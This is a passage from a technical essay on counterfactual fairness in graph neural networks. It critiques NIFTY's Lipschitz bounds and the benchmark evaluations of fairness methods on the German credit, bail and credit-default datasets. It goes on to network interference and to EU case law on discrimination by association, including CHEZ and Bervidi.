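The formula also suggests a way to get a valid limit of 1. If the network averages over neighbours, D drops out and each factor becomes a_k + n_k. A designer could then rescale both matrices so that their norms add up to at most 1 in every layer. Rescaling W_a alone isn't enough, because a_k is then already 1 and any nonzero neighbour weight pushes the sum above 1. *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (2026) also tracks both kinds of weights. It derives bounds that don't depend on the number of nodes for networks including those in which a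 node takes the largest or smallest of its neighbours' values.

### What a limit of 1 allows

Even where Theorem 2 is correct, it permits embeddings that depend entirely on S. For example, a one-layer encoder that outputs the person's S has a W_a with norm 1 and a W_n of zero. Flipping S moves the embedding from 0 to 1, which is within the limit, but a classifier that approves everyone with an embedding above 0.5 would approve one group and reject the other. The similarity loss would penalise this encoder, but rescaling the weights does not rule it out.

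The remaining result, Proposition 1, is that if the embeddings are counterfactually fair, then so are the predictions of any classifier that uses only the embeddings. The proof starts from the assumption, mentioned in the previous section, that the mutual information I between S and the embedding z is zero:

0 ≤ I(S; Ŷ) ≤ I(S; z) = 0

The middle inequality holds because a classifier cannot extract information about S that the embedding z doesn't contain. Theorem 2 does not establish the proposition's assumption, because it only limits how far a flip can move an embedding. So the theorem and the proposition together do not prove that NIFTY's predictions are fair. The bound in Theorem 2 would have to be zero even to show that flips have no effect, but after rescaling it is always 1.

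Whether a change of 1 is large depends on the scale of the embeddings. Suppose an encoder passes on S and savings unchanged. If the lender records savings in thousands of dollars, flipping S moves an embedding as far as a $1,000 difference in savings does. If it records them in dollars, flipping S moves the embedding only as far as a $1 difference does. The theorem gives the same limit in both cases. Ding, Song and Zang (2026), in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, describe a similar problem in models that perform several tasks at once, where differences in the scale of the learned vectors can distort comparisons of the methods' fairness. They propose auditing every method with the same fixed tolerance. Under this audit, some methods that only balance the tasks against each other turned out to be less biased than one might assume methods designed for fairness to be.

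A small change in an embedding can also change the decision. Suppose the classifier computes a score, c · z plus a constant, converts it to a probability of repayment with the logistic function, and approves the applicant if the score is positive. If a flip moves z by at most ε, the score changes by at most |c|ε. An applicant with a 50.1% predicted probability of repayment has a score of only 0.004, so a tiny change can get her rejected.

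The bound therefore protects only people whose scores are far enough from zero:

| Length of c | Limit on the change in z | Decision is safe if the probability is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | above 73% or below 27% |
| 1 | 2 | above 88% or below 12% |
| 5 | 1 | above 99.3% or below 0.7% |

The second row applies to Ana's two-layer network. NIFTY's algorithm rescales only the encoder's self-weights, so training can still make c longer. The rescaling may still help in practice. Agarwal and colleagues found lower unfairness scores with it even when they left out the similarity loss, but the theorem does not guarantee that result.

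### Bounding the whole network's output

One can measure how sensitive the model's final output is to its input instead of limiting each layer's weights. *Promoting Fairness in GNNs* (Jia and Zhang, 2023) does this with a method called JacoLip, which Jia, Zhang and Vosoughi later presented at a conference in *Aligning Relational Learning with Lipschitz Fairness* (2024). For each node, JacoLip computes the Jacobian, a table of slopes that shows how fast each output changes as each of the node's own features changes. It combines the slopes into one number per node, takes the largest over all nodes, and adds a multiple of it to the training loss.

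Because the slopes describe the whole network, they include the effect of information that travels to a neighbour and back. In Ana's two-layer network, the slope of her output with respect to her own S is 2, which is correct for a flip of her S alone.

However, the table for each node contains only that node's own features. The previous section's one-layer encoder, which adds up only the neighbours' S, would therefore have a slope of zero. This means the number that JacoLip penalises can be smaller than the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. For Ana's network, it is 2, while the true constant is 4. If Ana's feature rises by 2 and each friend's by 1, Ana's output rises by 8 and each friend's by 4.

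Slopes can also miss the effect of a flip, because S jumps from 0 to 1 without passing through the values in between. Take the output

max(0, 2S − 0.5) − max(0, 2S − 1.5)

The function is 0 when S = 0 and 1 when S = 1, and its slope is zero at both points. All of the increase happens between them, at values of S that nobody has.

JacoLip aims to preserve rankings, which differs from NIFTY's aim and does not involve a sensitive attribute. If person j resembles person i more than person k does, the predictions should keep that order. Jia and Zhang measured this with a score from 0 to 100 that compares rankings of the ten most similar nodes. On a citation network, the penalty raised the score of an ordinary graph network from 47.3 to 49.8, while accuracy fell from 72.5% to 72.4%. On a network of computer scientists who had written papers together, adding the penalty to Redress, an earlier method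 with the same aim, raised the score from 55.0 to 68.2 with almost no change in accuracy.

These gains are empirical. A small Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself preserve rankings, since a network that gives everyone the same output has a constant of zero but doesn't rank anyone. The results also don't show what would happen to anyone's prediction if their race or sex were different.

### Tighter bounds

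Multiplying the norms of separate layers often overstates the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Suppose the first layer doubles one coordinate and leaves the other alone, and the second layer does the reverse. Each has a norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they only double every vector. Computing the norm of the combined layers avoids this, but the matrices can be very large. The German graph has 1,000 clients with 16 numbers each, so a layer acts on 16,000 numbers at once.

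In *Training Graph Neural Networks Subject to a Tight Lipschitz Constraint*, Juvina, Neacșu and colleagues (2024) use the graph's structure to shrink these matrices by a factor of the number of nodes squared, which is a million for the German graph. They train networks under a limit on the resulting constant to defend them against attackers who alter features. These attacks, like an attribute flip, leave the edges unchanged.

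Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint*, bring a tight bound into fairness training. Their conference slides for *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint* give it in a form equivalent to

‖(W_a¹ + hW_n¹)(W_a² + hW_n²) ⋯ (W_aᴷ + hW_nᴷ)‖

apart from a constant factor, where h is a number that depends on the graph. Unlike the bound in NIFTY's theorems, this one includes the neighbour weights. If h is the norm of the adjacency matrix, which is 2 for Ana's network, the expression equals (1 + 2 × 0.5)² = 4, the true constant.

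Chen and colleagues use the bound to keep training stable while their method masks features to make predictions fairer between groups. They do not use it to guarantee that flipping S leaves a person's prediction unchanged. Even an exact Lipschitz constant describes the worst combination of changes to everyone's features, and a single flip may have a smaller effect. Flipping Ana's S moves her own value by 2, half of what the constant of 4 would allow. For people already in the network, a developer can find the exact effect of a flip without a bound by running the encoder twice, once with each value of S.

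## Did training with these methods make predictions fairer?

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues tested NIFTY by flipping each person's recorded sensitive attribute, S, and found that far fewer predictions changed in models trained with NIFTY. But a model that gives everyone the same answer also passes this test, and in several experiments on two of their three datasets, models gave nearly everyone the same answer.

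### The 2021 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues built three networks from existing tables of data about individuals.

| | German credit | Bail | Credit default |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 18,876 | 30,000 |
| Links | 22,242 | 321,308 | 1,436,858 |
| Sensitive attribute | sex | race | age (25 or under, over 25) |
| Prediction | good or bad credit risk | whether a released defendant will commit a violent crime | whether a cardholder will default |

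The researchers trained five designs of graph neural network on each of three datasets, with and without NIFTY, and averaged the results of five runs. With NIFTY, the unfairness score fell in all 15 combinations of dataset and design, by an average of 92.01%. The instability score, which counts the predicted labels that change when random noise is added to the features, also fell in all 15, by an average of 60.87%.

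They measured predictive performance with AUROC and F1. AUROC is the probability that the network ranks a random person with the positive label above a random person with the negative one, so random guessing scores 50%. F1 combines precision P, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with recall R, the share of truly positive people whom the network finds: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). The table gives some of the results in percent, first without NIFTY and then with it. GCN (graph convolutional network) and GraphSAGE are two standard network designs.

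| Data and design | Unfairness score | AUROC | F1 | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, GCN | 21.36 → 1.12 | 74.00 → 70.32 | 80.05 → 81.98 | 41.94 → 15.08 |
| Bail, GCN | 9.02 → 0.84 | 86.52 → 81.40 | 77.50 → 69.24 | 8.49 → 3.16 |
| Bail, GraphSAGE | 6.39 → 0.46 | 91.29 → 92.43 | 81.58 → 82.08 | 1.82 → 6.43 |
| Credit default, GCN | 2.04 → 0.63 | 72.97 → 71.92 | 82.02 → 81.99 | 10.76 → 12.40 |

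Agarwal and colleagues write that NIFTY achieved this "without sacrificing predictive performance". Their results on the bail dataset contradict that claim. Three of the five designs lost between 5 and 10 points of AUROC and between 8 and 12 points of F1, while the other two improved a little. On the other two datasets, AUROC fell in nine of ten cases, but never by more than 4 points.

The parity gap fell in 13 of the 15 combinations, although NIFTY isn't designed to reduce it. In one of the exceptions, GraphSAGE on the bail data, predictions almost stopped responding to a defendant's recorded race, but the gap between Black and white defendants more than tripled. Other features, including those of neighbours, can still act as proxies for race.

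Agarwal and colleagues also tested NIFTY's two components separately, using the GCN on the bail data.

| Version | Unfairness score | AUROC | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 9.02 | 86.52 | 8.49 |
| Rescaled weights only | 2.61 | 80.02 | 5.86 |
| Similarity loss only | 1.64 | 84.83 | 4.29 |
| Both | 0.84 | 81.40 | 3.16 |

The researchers conclude that the similarity loss and the rescaling are both necessary, but the evidence for adding the rescaling is weak. The unfairness score was 1.64 (standard deviation 1.58) with the similarity loss alone and 0.84 (standard deviation 0.68) with the full method. With five runs each, this difference could easily be chance. The rescaling also seems to cause most of the drop in AUROC. Used alone, it lowered AUROC by 6.5 points, compared with 1.7 for the similarity loss.

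The results also depend on λ, the weight of the similarity loss. With one design on the German data, a λ of just 0.1 cut the unfairness score by 94.29%. Agarwal and colleagues found almost no flips and no loss of predictive performance when λ was between 0.1 and 0.5, but performance fell at higher values. The main experiments used 0.6, which is above this range.

### What a score of zero can hide

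A lender that approves everyone has an unfairness score of zero, an instability score of zero and no parity gap. One might expect a performance measure to expose such a lender, but F1 doesn't do so when most applicants are good risks. Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, count 700 people with the positive label among the 1,000 German clients. If a lender approves all of them, its precision is 0.7 and its recall is 1, so

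F1 = (2 × 0.7 × 1) / (0.7 + 1) ≈ 0.8235

The sample run that Agarwal and colleagues published with their code has exactly this F1, 0.8235. In that run, neither flips nor noise changed any predictions. The network apparently rejected very few people, though it must have rejected some, because its approval rates for men and women differed by about one percentage point. Its AUROC was 72%, so its probabilities still contained information about who would repay. But almost all of them must have been above 50%, so the decisions contained hardly any of that information.

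The averages in the 2021 paper partly fit this pattern. On the German data, NIFTY lowered the GCN's AUROC but raised its F1, which can happen when a network ranks people less accurately but approves more of them. A parity gap of 15 points remained, so in at least one of the five runs the network didn't approve everyone.

The unfairness score also counts only changes that cross the decision threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the score includes a flip that lowers an applicant's predicted probability of repayment from 51% to 49%, but not one that lowers it from 95% to 55%. Training can therefore reduce a network's score by moving predicted probabilities away from the threshold, even if they still depend on S.

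Valdivia, Barros and colleagues, in *FairGNN-Bagging*, retrained NIFTY on the same three datasets with ten random seeds. In the credit-default data, 78% of people have the positive label, so giving everyone that label yields an F1 of 87.56%. All eleven methods compared, including the ordinary GCN, scored between 87.57% and 87.67%. NIFTY reduced the unfairness score on this dataset from 5.58% to 0.75%, but none of the methods had an appreciably higher F1 than giving everyone the positive label.

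A network can't get a high F1 on the bail data by giving everyone the positive label, because only 38% of people have it and the resulting F1 would be about 55%. In this experiment, NIFTY's unfairness score was 0.88%, down from 5.08% for the GCN, but its F1 was 64.92%, down from 83.44%. Valdivia and colleagues suggest that the bail data contain less bias than the other two datasets, leaving fairness methods less to correct. If they are right, NIFTY's predictions worsened most on the dataset that least needed correction.

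The percentage improvement also depends on the starting point. Valdivia and colleagues' ordinary GCN had an unfairness score of 3.88% on the German data, compared with 21.36% in the 2021 experiment. NIFTY lowered the score to about 1% in both experiments, a reduction of 75% in theirs and 95% in the earlier one. When they combined the votes of 20 NIFTY networks, the score fell to zero and the F1 was 82.63%, again close to that of approving everyone.

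### Links computed from features

None of the three networks records actual relationships. Agarwal and colleagues computed the links from people's features, using the similarity

1 / (1 + d)

where d is the Minkowski distance between two lists of features. (Minkowski distances are a family that includes ordinary straight-line distance.) They linked two German clients if their similarity reached 80% of the maximum. For the bail and credit-default data, the thresholds were 60% and 70%.

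This makes it questionable to flip S and leave the links alone. Suppose d is the straight-line distance over all features including S, and a link requires a similarity of at least 0.4, so a distance of at most 1.5. Dora and Emil both have S = 0, and Felix has S = 1. Emil and Felix are each 1.4 away from Dora in their other features. Her similarity to Emil is 1/2.4 ≈ 0.42, so they are linked. Her distance from Felix is √(1.4² + 1²) ≈ 1.72, which gives a similarity of 0.37 and no link. If Dora's S were 1, the two similarities would swap, and the rule would link her to Felix instead of Emil. NIFTY's flipped copy of Dora has S = 1 but is still linked to Emil, a combination the rule would never produce.

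The problem would remain even if the distance left out S, as long as it included features that S affects. With real friendships, nobody knows exactly how a person's links would have changed. Here the researchers wrote the equation for the links, so they could have applied it again after each flip.

The links depend on S to some extent. In the German network, 81% of links join clients of the same sex, whereas random pairing would give about 57%, given the numbers of men and women.

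### A network that ignores the links

Links computed from features can't add information that the features don't contain, so Qian and colleagues compared graph methods with a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network that processes each person's record separately. They also included FairGNN, which trains the encoder so that a second network can't predict S from the embeddings. They tuned every method and averaged five runs. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC and then the parity gap, in percent.

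| Method | German credit | Bail | Credit default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without links | 72.5 / 7.3 | 90.7 / 0.8 | 71.4 / 2.3 |
| GCN | 73.8 / 36.7 | 88.8 / 7.4 | 67.6 / 11.5 |
| FairGNN | 62.5 / 1.8 | 89.1 / 7.3 | 69.0 / 4.4 |
| NIFTY | 69.3 / 4.8 | 81.3 / 5.0 | 68.9 / 8.6 |

On the bail data, the network without links had the highest AUROC and by far the smallest parity gap, so discarding the links would have worked better than using NIFTY. On the German data, FairGNN and NIFTY had smaller parity gaps than the ordinary network, so Qian and colleagues go too far when they write that the ordinary network beats both methods on every measure.

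The credit-default result is also less impressive than it looks, because the ordinary network probably gave everyone the positive label in four of its five runs, and its apparent fairness comes mostly from those runs. Its parity gap averaged 2.26 with a standard deviation of 4.51, which is almost exactly what four runs with a gap of zero and one with a gap of 11.3 would produce. The other measures fit the same pattern. If four runs gave everyone the positive label, each had an accuracy of 77.9%, and the reported average of 76.91% implies 73.0% for the fifth. The standard deviation would then be 1.94, as reported.

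On the German data, none of the four methods was much more accurate than approving everyone, which is right 70% of the time. Their accuracy ranged from 69.8% to 71.5%.

*DHG-Bench* (2025) compares an ordinary network with 17 hypergraph networks, in which one link can join more than two people. On the three datasets, the ordinary network again had the smallest gaps between groups, but this time it also had the lowest accuracy. The ranking of the hypergraph networks changed from one dataset to another, so it is risky to recommend a method because it did well on one of them. For example, the fairest hypergraph network on the credit-default data had the second-largest parity gap among the 17 on the German data.

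### When training stops

A network changes with every round of training, so researchers have to choose which version to report. They usually do this by testing each version on validation data, which they keep separate from the training and test data. Qian and colleagues found three rules for choosing a version in the published code and applied each to NIFTY on the German data.

| Rule | Accuracy | F1 | Parity gap |
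|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest group gaps among versions above a preset accuracy and AUROC | 69.20 | 81.36 | 2.58 |
| Lowest loss | 69.20 | 80.31 | 8.16 |
| Highest AUROC | 61.60 | 68.63 | 5.55 |

For the same method and data, the parity gap is more than three times as large under one rule for selecting a model's version as under another. This matters for the 2021 comparison, which selected NIFTY's version by lowest loss and FairGNN's by highest AUROC. Selecting by AUROC ignores fairness, and FairGNN was supposed to give up some AUROC for fairness.

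In 2021, FairGNN had a larger parity gap than NIFTY on all three datasets, including 38.12% against 15.08% on the German data. When Qian and colleagues used the same rule for both methods, FairGNN had the smaller gap on the German and credit-default data but still had the larger one on the bail data. They also retuned both methods, so the rule may not explain the whole reversal.

Selecting by AUROC can also favor a model that makes the same prediction for everyone. Qian and colleagues trained FairGNN to predict whether professional basketball players earned more than the league's median salary, with nationality as the sensitive attribute. The version with the highest AUROC on the validation data predicted that no player earned more than the median. Its AUROC on the test data was 79.80%, higher than under any other selection rule, and both of its group gaps were zero. But because it never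 predicted a high salary, its F1 was also zero.

Their own rule first discards versions whose accuracy, AUROC or F1 falls more than 5% to 10% below its best value. It then selects the remaining version with the smallest sum of the gaps between groups in demographic parity and equality of opportunity. This treats all methods alike, but where most people have the positive label, it doesn't exclude versions that give everyone the same answer. On the credit-default data, approving everyone gives high accuracy, a high F1 and no gaps, and AUROC can still be good because it depends on the ranking of the probabilities. The rule would therefore tend to select such a version, which may be why the ordinary network gave everyone the same answer in most of its runs.

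### Replacement datasets

Qian and colleagues built seven new datasets in which links help prediction but also make it less fair. Two are entirely artificial, with 5,000 people each. A program draws each person's S and true label, then 48 features that depend on them. It then links pairs of people at random, with a probability that depends on their S and labels.

Three more datasets are revised versions of the old ones. In the German one, Qian and colleagues deleted 4,000 links between people of the same sex with different labels, and added 2,500 links between people who shared both sex and label. The GCN's AUROC rose from 73.8% to 87.2%. But the new links depend on who turned out to be a good credit risk, which a lender can't know in advance. The revised data can be used to test whether a method can use informative links, but the results provide little evidence about lending.

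The last two datasets come from Twitter, and their links record who follows whom. Sport contains 3,508 professional basketball and baseball players, and the task is to predict a player's sport, with race as the sensitive attribute. Occupation contains 6,951 users who work in psychology or computer science, and the task is to predict their field, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The next table gives AUROC and then the parity gap.

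| Dataset | Without links | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial 1 | 87.3 / 1.8 | 94.6 / 11.0 | 93.1 / 1.8 | 88.5 / 15.8 |
| Artificial 2 | 78.5 / 10.5 | 86.7 / 22.0 | 82.8 / 1.2 | 80.1 / 31.9 |
| New German | 72.5 / 7.3 | 87.2 / 24.5 | 83.8 / 18.9 | 80.1 / 4.3 |
| New bail | 90.7 / 0.8 | 96.4 / 10.0 | 95.8 / 9.3 | 87.0 / 5.4 |
| New credit default | 71.4 / 2.3 | 91.5 / 16.9 | 84.3 / 6.8 | 76.4 / 6.9 |
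| Sport | 73.5 / 30.4 | 98.7 / 81.1 | 98.7 / 78.5 | 96.8 / 70.2 |
| Occupation | 85.2 / 21.4 | 87.9 / 25.2 | 86.5 / 22.8 | 83.3 / 20.9 |

The links now improve the GCN's predictions on every dataset but also widen its parity gap. NIFTY's gap was smaller than the GCN's on five of the seven datasets. Compared with the network without links, NIFTY did better on both measures on the new German data and worse on both on the new bail data.

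NIFTY made the gap larger on both artificial datasets, likely because half of the 48 features in each are noisy signals of S that stay the same when S is flipped. FairGNN, which tries to remove any information about S from the embeddings, reduced the gap to less than 2 points on both.

Demographic parity is a poor standard for Sport because more than 92% of the players in each racial group play the same sport, and that sport is different for each group. A predictor that made no mistakes would have a parity gap of about 85 points, so NIFTY's gap of 70 is smaller partly because it makes errors.

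The benchmark measures whether NIFTY narrows gaps between groups, which Agarwal and colleagues had reported as a side effect. It does not test NIFTY's main aim, because it includes no attribute flips or other counterfactual tests.

### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

The criticism has had some influence. In *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, Nasiri (2025) repeats the objection to links built from similar features and plans to generate data with the method of Qian and colleagues. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) draws new datasets from knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts, and uses people's occupations as the labels. The results differed from those on the older datasets. On several graphs, methods designed to improve fairness often made predictions more accurate but less fair.

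*Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* (2025) still uses all three old datasets, with links between people who have similar features. Zhu and colleagues also test their 2026 method on the bail and credit-default data, but they add a Slovak social network and three artificial datasets. One of the artificial datasets has heavily biased features and completely fair links, so researchers can see which source of bias a method removes.

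On the German data, a model can still get a high F1 score by giving nearly everyone the same answer. *Fair Graph Neural Network with Supervised Contrastive Regularization* (Tavassoli Kejani, Dornaika and Loubes, 2024) compared eight methods on these data. The paper's own method had the best F1, 82.38%, while approving everyone would give about 82.35%.

In *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the German network by linking each client to the ten most similar ones. They report that most models "collapse to the mode", meaning that the models give everyone the most common label. NIFTY had a parity gap of zero and an F1 of 83.18%, but its AUROC was 50%, so it ranked clients no better than chance. Logistic regression, a much simpler method that doesn't use links, had the same F1 and parity gap.

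Averaged over all the datasets in that study, NIFTY was less accurate than an ordinary GCN (59.9% against 66.4%) and had a slightly larger parity gap (10.1% against 8.6%). The results varied so much between datasets that the difference in the gap means little. Reweighting had the best average balance between accuracy and parity, with 70.3% accuracy and a 5.2% parity gap. This method, from 2009, ignores links and gives some training examples more weight than others.

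## When neighbours influence one another, whose attribute should be changed?

In a network, Ana's outcome can depend on other people's attributes as well as her own. If Ana's friends had belonged to another group, they might have earned more, lent her money or told her about better jobs. The phrase "if Ana's S had been different" therefore leaves open what S her friends have in the altered world and whether they are still her friends.

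### The assumption that people do not affect each other

Let X_u(s_1, …, s_n) be the savings that person u would have had if the attributes of the n people in the network had been s_1, …, s_n. When S is 0 or 1, there are 2ⁿ possible lists of attributes. In a network of Ana and her four friends, Ana's savings alone have 2⁵ = 32 potential values.

The 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness needs only two of them, one for each value of Ana's own S, because its causal models contain the variables of a single person. This amounts to assuming that

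X_u(s_1, …, s_n) = X_u(s_u)

Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), a review, defines interference as some individuals' treatments affecting the potential outcomes of others. In that literature a treatment is usually something like a vaccine, but here it is the sensitive attribute.

Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, distinguish three ways interference can arise. In direct interference, one person's treatment affects another's outcome without any step in between, as when an employer passes Ana over for a raise because of her friends' race. In contagion, one person's outcome affects another's. For example, a friend who earns little because of his race may borrow from Ana and so reduce her savings. In allocational interference, the treatment sorts people into groups whose members then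 influence each other. Ana's race may have affected which school she went to, and so whom she met.

In a large network, 2ⁿ potential values per person are too many to work with. Researchers therefore usually assume that other people's attributes matter only through some summary, such as the share of a person's neighbours with S = 1. The function that computes this summary is called an exposure mapping. When only the share matters, Ana's 32 potential values reduce to ten, one for each combination of her own S (two possible values) and the number of her friends with S = 1 (five possible values).

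### Ana's savings

Let m be the share of a person's neighbours with S = 1, and suppose that savings, in thousands of dollars, follow the equation

X = U + 2S + 4m

Belonging to the group with S = 1 adds $2,000 to a person's savings. Having only friends from that group, compared with having none, adds $4,000. Ana has S = 0 and savings of $5,000. One of her four friends has S = 1, so her m is 0.25. In thousands of dollars, abduction gives U = 5 − 0 − 1 = 4.

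A lender that knows the effect of a person's own S but overlooks interference might score applicants by X − 2S. Whether this score is fair to Ana depends on whose attribute changes.

*Your Neighbor Matters* is a paper on lending and similar decisions in social networks. In it, *Your Neighbor Matters* (2024) proposes two requirements. Self-fairness means that the decision about a person doesn't depend on her own sensitive attribute when her neighbours' attributes are fixed. Peer-fairness means that it doesn't depend on her neighbours' attributes when her own is fixed. Write Ŷ_u(a, b) for the prediction about u if her own attribute had been a and her neighbours' attributes had been the list b. When the record determines U exactly, the two requirements come to

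Ŷ_u(0, b) = Ŷ_u(1, b)

Ŷ_u(a, b) = Ŷ_u(a, b′)

If Ana's S alone had been 1, her savings would have been 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 and her score 7 − 2 = 5, the same as now. The lender's score is therefore self-fair as long as her friendships stay the same. But it is not peer-fair, because her score would be 4 if all her friends had S = 0 and 8 if they all had S = 1.

Ordinary group comparisons can miss this kind of unfairness completely. Suppose S is race, friendships form regardless of S, and a lender approves only applicants whose friends mostly have S = 1. The lender approves the same share of both groups, and an applicant's own S makes no difference, yet every decision depends on the race of the applicant's friends.

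Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data*, compare two worlds in which everyone has the same attribute. Their condition for a fair classifier h is

E[h(x) | do(s⁺)] = E[h(x) | do(s⁻)]

where E stands for the average, s⁺ and s⁻ are the favoured and disfavoured values of S, and do(s) gives everyone in the network the value s. The lender's score fails here too, since Ana would get 8 if everyone had S = 1 and 4 if everyone had S = 0.

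Ma and colleagues set the strictest requirement, which they call graph counterfactual fairness. An encoder satisfies it if, for every node u,

P((z_u)_{S←s′} | X, G) = P((z_u)_{S←s″} | X, G)

for all possible lists s′ and s″ of n attributes. Here z_u is the embedding of u, and X and G are the recorded features and links of the whole network. The intervention changes the features and links as well as the attributes, so each side describes the embedding that u would have had in a world where the given people belonged to the given groups.

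### How the requirements differ

The next table shows the results of these tests for four scores. Ana's friendships stay fixed throughout. Her own S is already 0, so setting everyone's S to 0 gives the same numbers as setting only her friends' S to 0.

| Whose S changes | Ana's S | m | X | X − 2S | X − 4m | X − 6S | X − 2S − 4m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0 | 0.25 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
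| Ana's only | 1 | 0.25 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Her friends', all to 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Her friends', all to 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Everyone's, to 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

U, the score in the last column, is the only one of the four that passes every test. X − 4m has the opposite fault to the lender's score, because it corrects for Ana's friends but not for Ana.

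Comparing two uniform worlds can guarantee little, as X − 6S shows. X − 6S gives Ana 4 points whether everyone has S = 0 or everyone has S = 1, and the same holds for anyone else with friends. But in the actual network, it would take 4 points from Ana for belonging to the group with S = 1, and it gives her up to 4 points for having friends in that group. These two effects cancel only when everybody's S changes together. Dai and colleagues' condition also averages over people, so effects on different people can cancel, which is why the 2017 paper rejected such a condition for separate individuals.

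Worlds with only one group are also hard to interpret. The $2,000 advantage of having S = 1 may exist because employers prefer that group to the other. If everyone had S = 1, employers could not prefer one group to the other, and the equation might no longer hold.

Self-fairness and peer-fairness together are equivalent to invariance under every assignment, provided that each holds for every value of the attributes held fixed and that only the attributes of the person and her neighbours affect the prediction. We can get from any assignment to another by changing Ana's attribute first and then her friends', and neither step alters the prediction. Testing each change only from the actual data isn't enough. Suppose Ana and her friends all have S = 0, and a lender gives a bonus to people who have S = 1 and whose friends all have S = 1. Changing only Ana's S or only her friends' doesn't earn her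 the bonus, but changing both does.

For the 1,000 clients in the German credit network, the number of possible assignments of S has 302 digits. Ma and colleagues therefore tested only three kinds, in which no clients, a random half or all of them have S = 1. They generated the features and links for each assignment from a causal model and measured how many predicted labels changed.

NIFTY had mixed results in this test. On an artificial network whose causal model Ma and colleagues had written, it raised the share of changed predictions from 10.1% to 20.8% with one neural network design and lowered it from 17.2% to 14.7% with another. On the bail and credit-default data, it cut the share from 4–13% to 3% or less. But nobody knows the true causal model for those data, so the altered features and links came from a simple model that Ma and colleagues had fitted.

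### When friendships and friends' savings change too

So far we have assumed that Ana keeps the same four friends. Under homophily, she would probably have had different friends if her S had been 1. Suppose three of her four friends would then have had S = 1. No one else's attribute has changed, but Ana's m is now 0.75, her savings are 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and the lender's score X − 2S is 7 instead of 5. The score therefore fails even the test that changes only Ana's attribute, which it passed before only because we held her friendships fixed.

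This also makes the wording of self-fairness ambiguous. "Fixed neighbours' attributes" could mean that every other person keeps their S, which allows Ana to have different friends. It could also mean that the S values around Ana stay as they are, which rules out any effect of her race on whom she knows. Someone who regards segregated friendships as part of the injustice will want the first reading, because it lets Ana's friendships change.

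Even with fixed friendships, Ana's attribute affects other people's data. Her friends have no other links, so each has m = 0. If Ana's S had been 1, each friend would have had m = 1 and $4,000 more in savings. A graph neural network that added the friends' average savings to Ana's score would then give her 4 more points. An attribute flip misses this effect because it leaves the friends' savings at their recorded values.

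By Lemma 1, a prediction is fair if it uses only variables that S does not affect. The same reasoning applies to network data. Nobody's S affects anybody's U, so a lender could use Ana's U and the U of each of her four friends. But the choice of whose U to use must not depend on S either. If Ana would have had different friends with a different S, their average U might also have been different, which would make a score based on it unfair.

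### Discrimination because of other people

The clearest argument against letting a decision depend on neighbours' race comes from European Union law, which prohibits discrimination by association. Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. The electricity company CHEZ had put all the district's meters on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground, where customers could not read them. In other districts it installed meters at 1.70 metres. CHEZ said it was responding to tampering and illegal connections. Nikolova complained of discrimination, although she is not Roma.

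In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the law protects her anyway. The EU's directive on racial equality prohibits less favourable treatment "on grounds of racial or ethnic origin", and only a few language versions specify that the origin must be the victim's own. The Court relied by analogy on its 2008 judgment in *Coleman*, in which an employee said her employer had treated her worse because she had a disabled child. The Court concluded that people outside an ethnic group can claim protection if they suffer alongside its members from a measure directed at that group.

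A test that changed only Nikolova's own ethnicity would have found nothing wrong, because her meter would have been just as high if she had been Roma. It would have been at 1.70 metres if her neighbours had not been Roma, so the company's practice was self-fair but not peer-fair. Ma and colleagues' definition covers her situation, but their three random assignments would almost never produce it. When everyone has the same S, nobody differs from their neighbours. The average person in their bail network has 34 neighbours, and when half of all people have S = 1, the chance that all 34 have S = 1 is about one in 17 billion.

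The Court did not decide whether CHEZ had discriminated directly or indirectly. The Open Society Justice Initiative, which litigated the case, says in its summary, *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*, that the practice would have been unjustified even if the company had acted purely for safety. The company agreed to move the meters before the Bulgarian court gave its final judgment.

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse on grounds of ethnic origin, and a lender that scored Ana by the recorded race of her friends would risk committing it. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral criterion puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. The friends' savings could be such a criterion, but the directive permits it if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. EU law therefore supports testing how predictions respond when neighbours' attributes change,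 but does not require every prediction to stay the same.

The Court has since extended the protection of associates in disability law. In the *Bervidi* case, a station operator had repeatedly asked for fixed working hours to care for her disabled son. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Discrimination at work* (2025), a press release on the judgment, states that protection against indirect discrimination extends to parents of disabled children. Concellón Fernández (2026), in *The Prohibition of Discrimination by Association Against Careers of Persons with Disabilities*, places the ruling in the same line of cases as *CHEZ*. The judgment also requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for such parents. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Bervidi* describes this requirement as an apparent change from *Coleman*. The Court explained the change by saying that the question had not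 come up in the earlier case.

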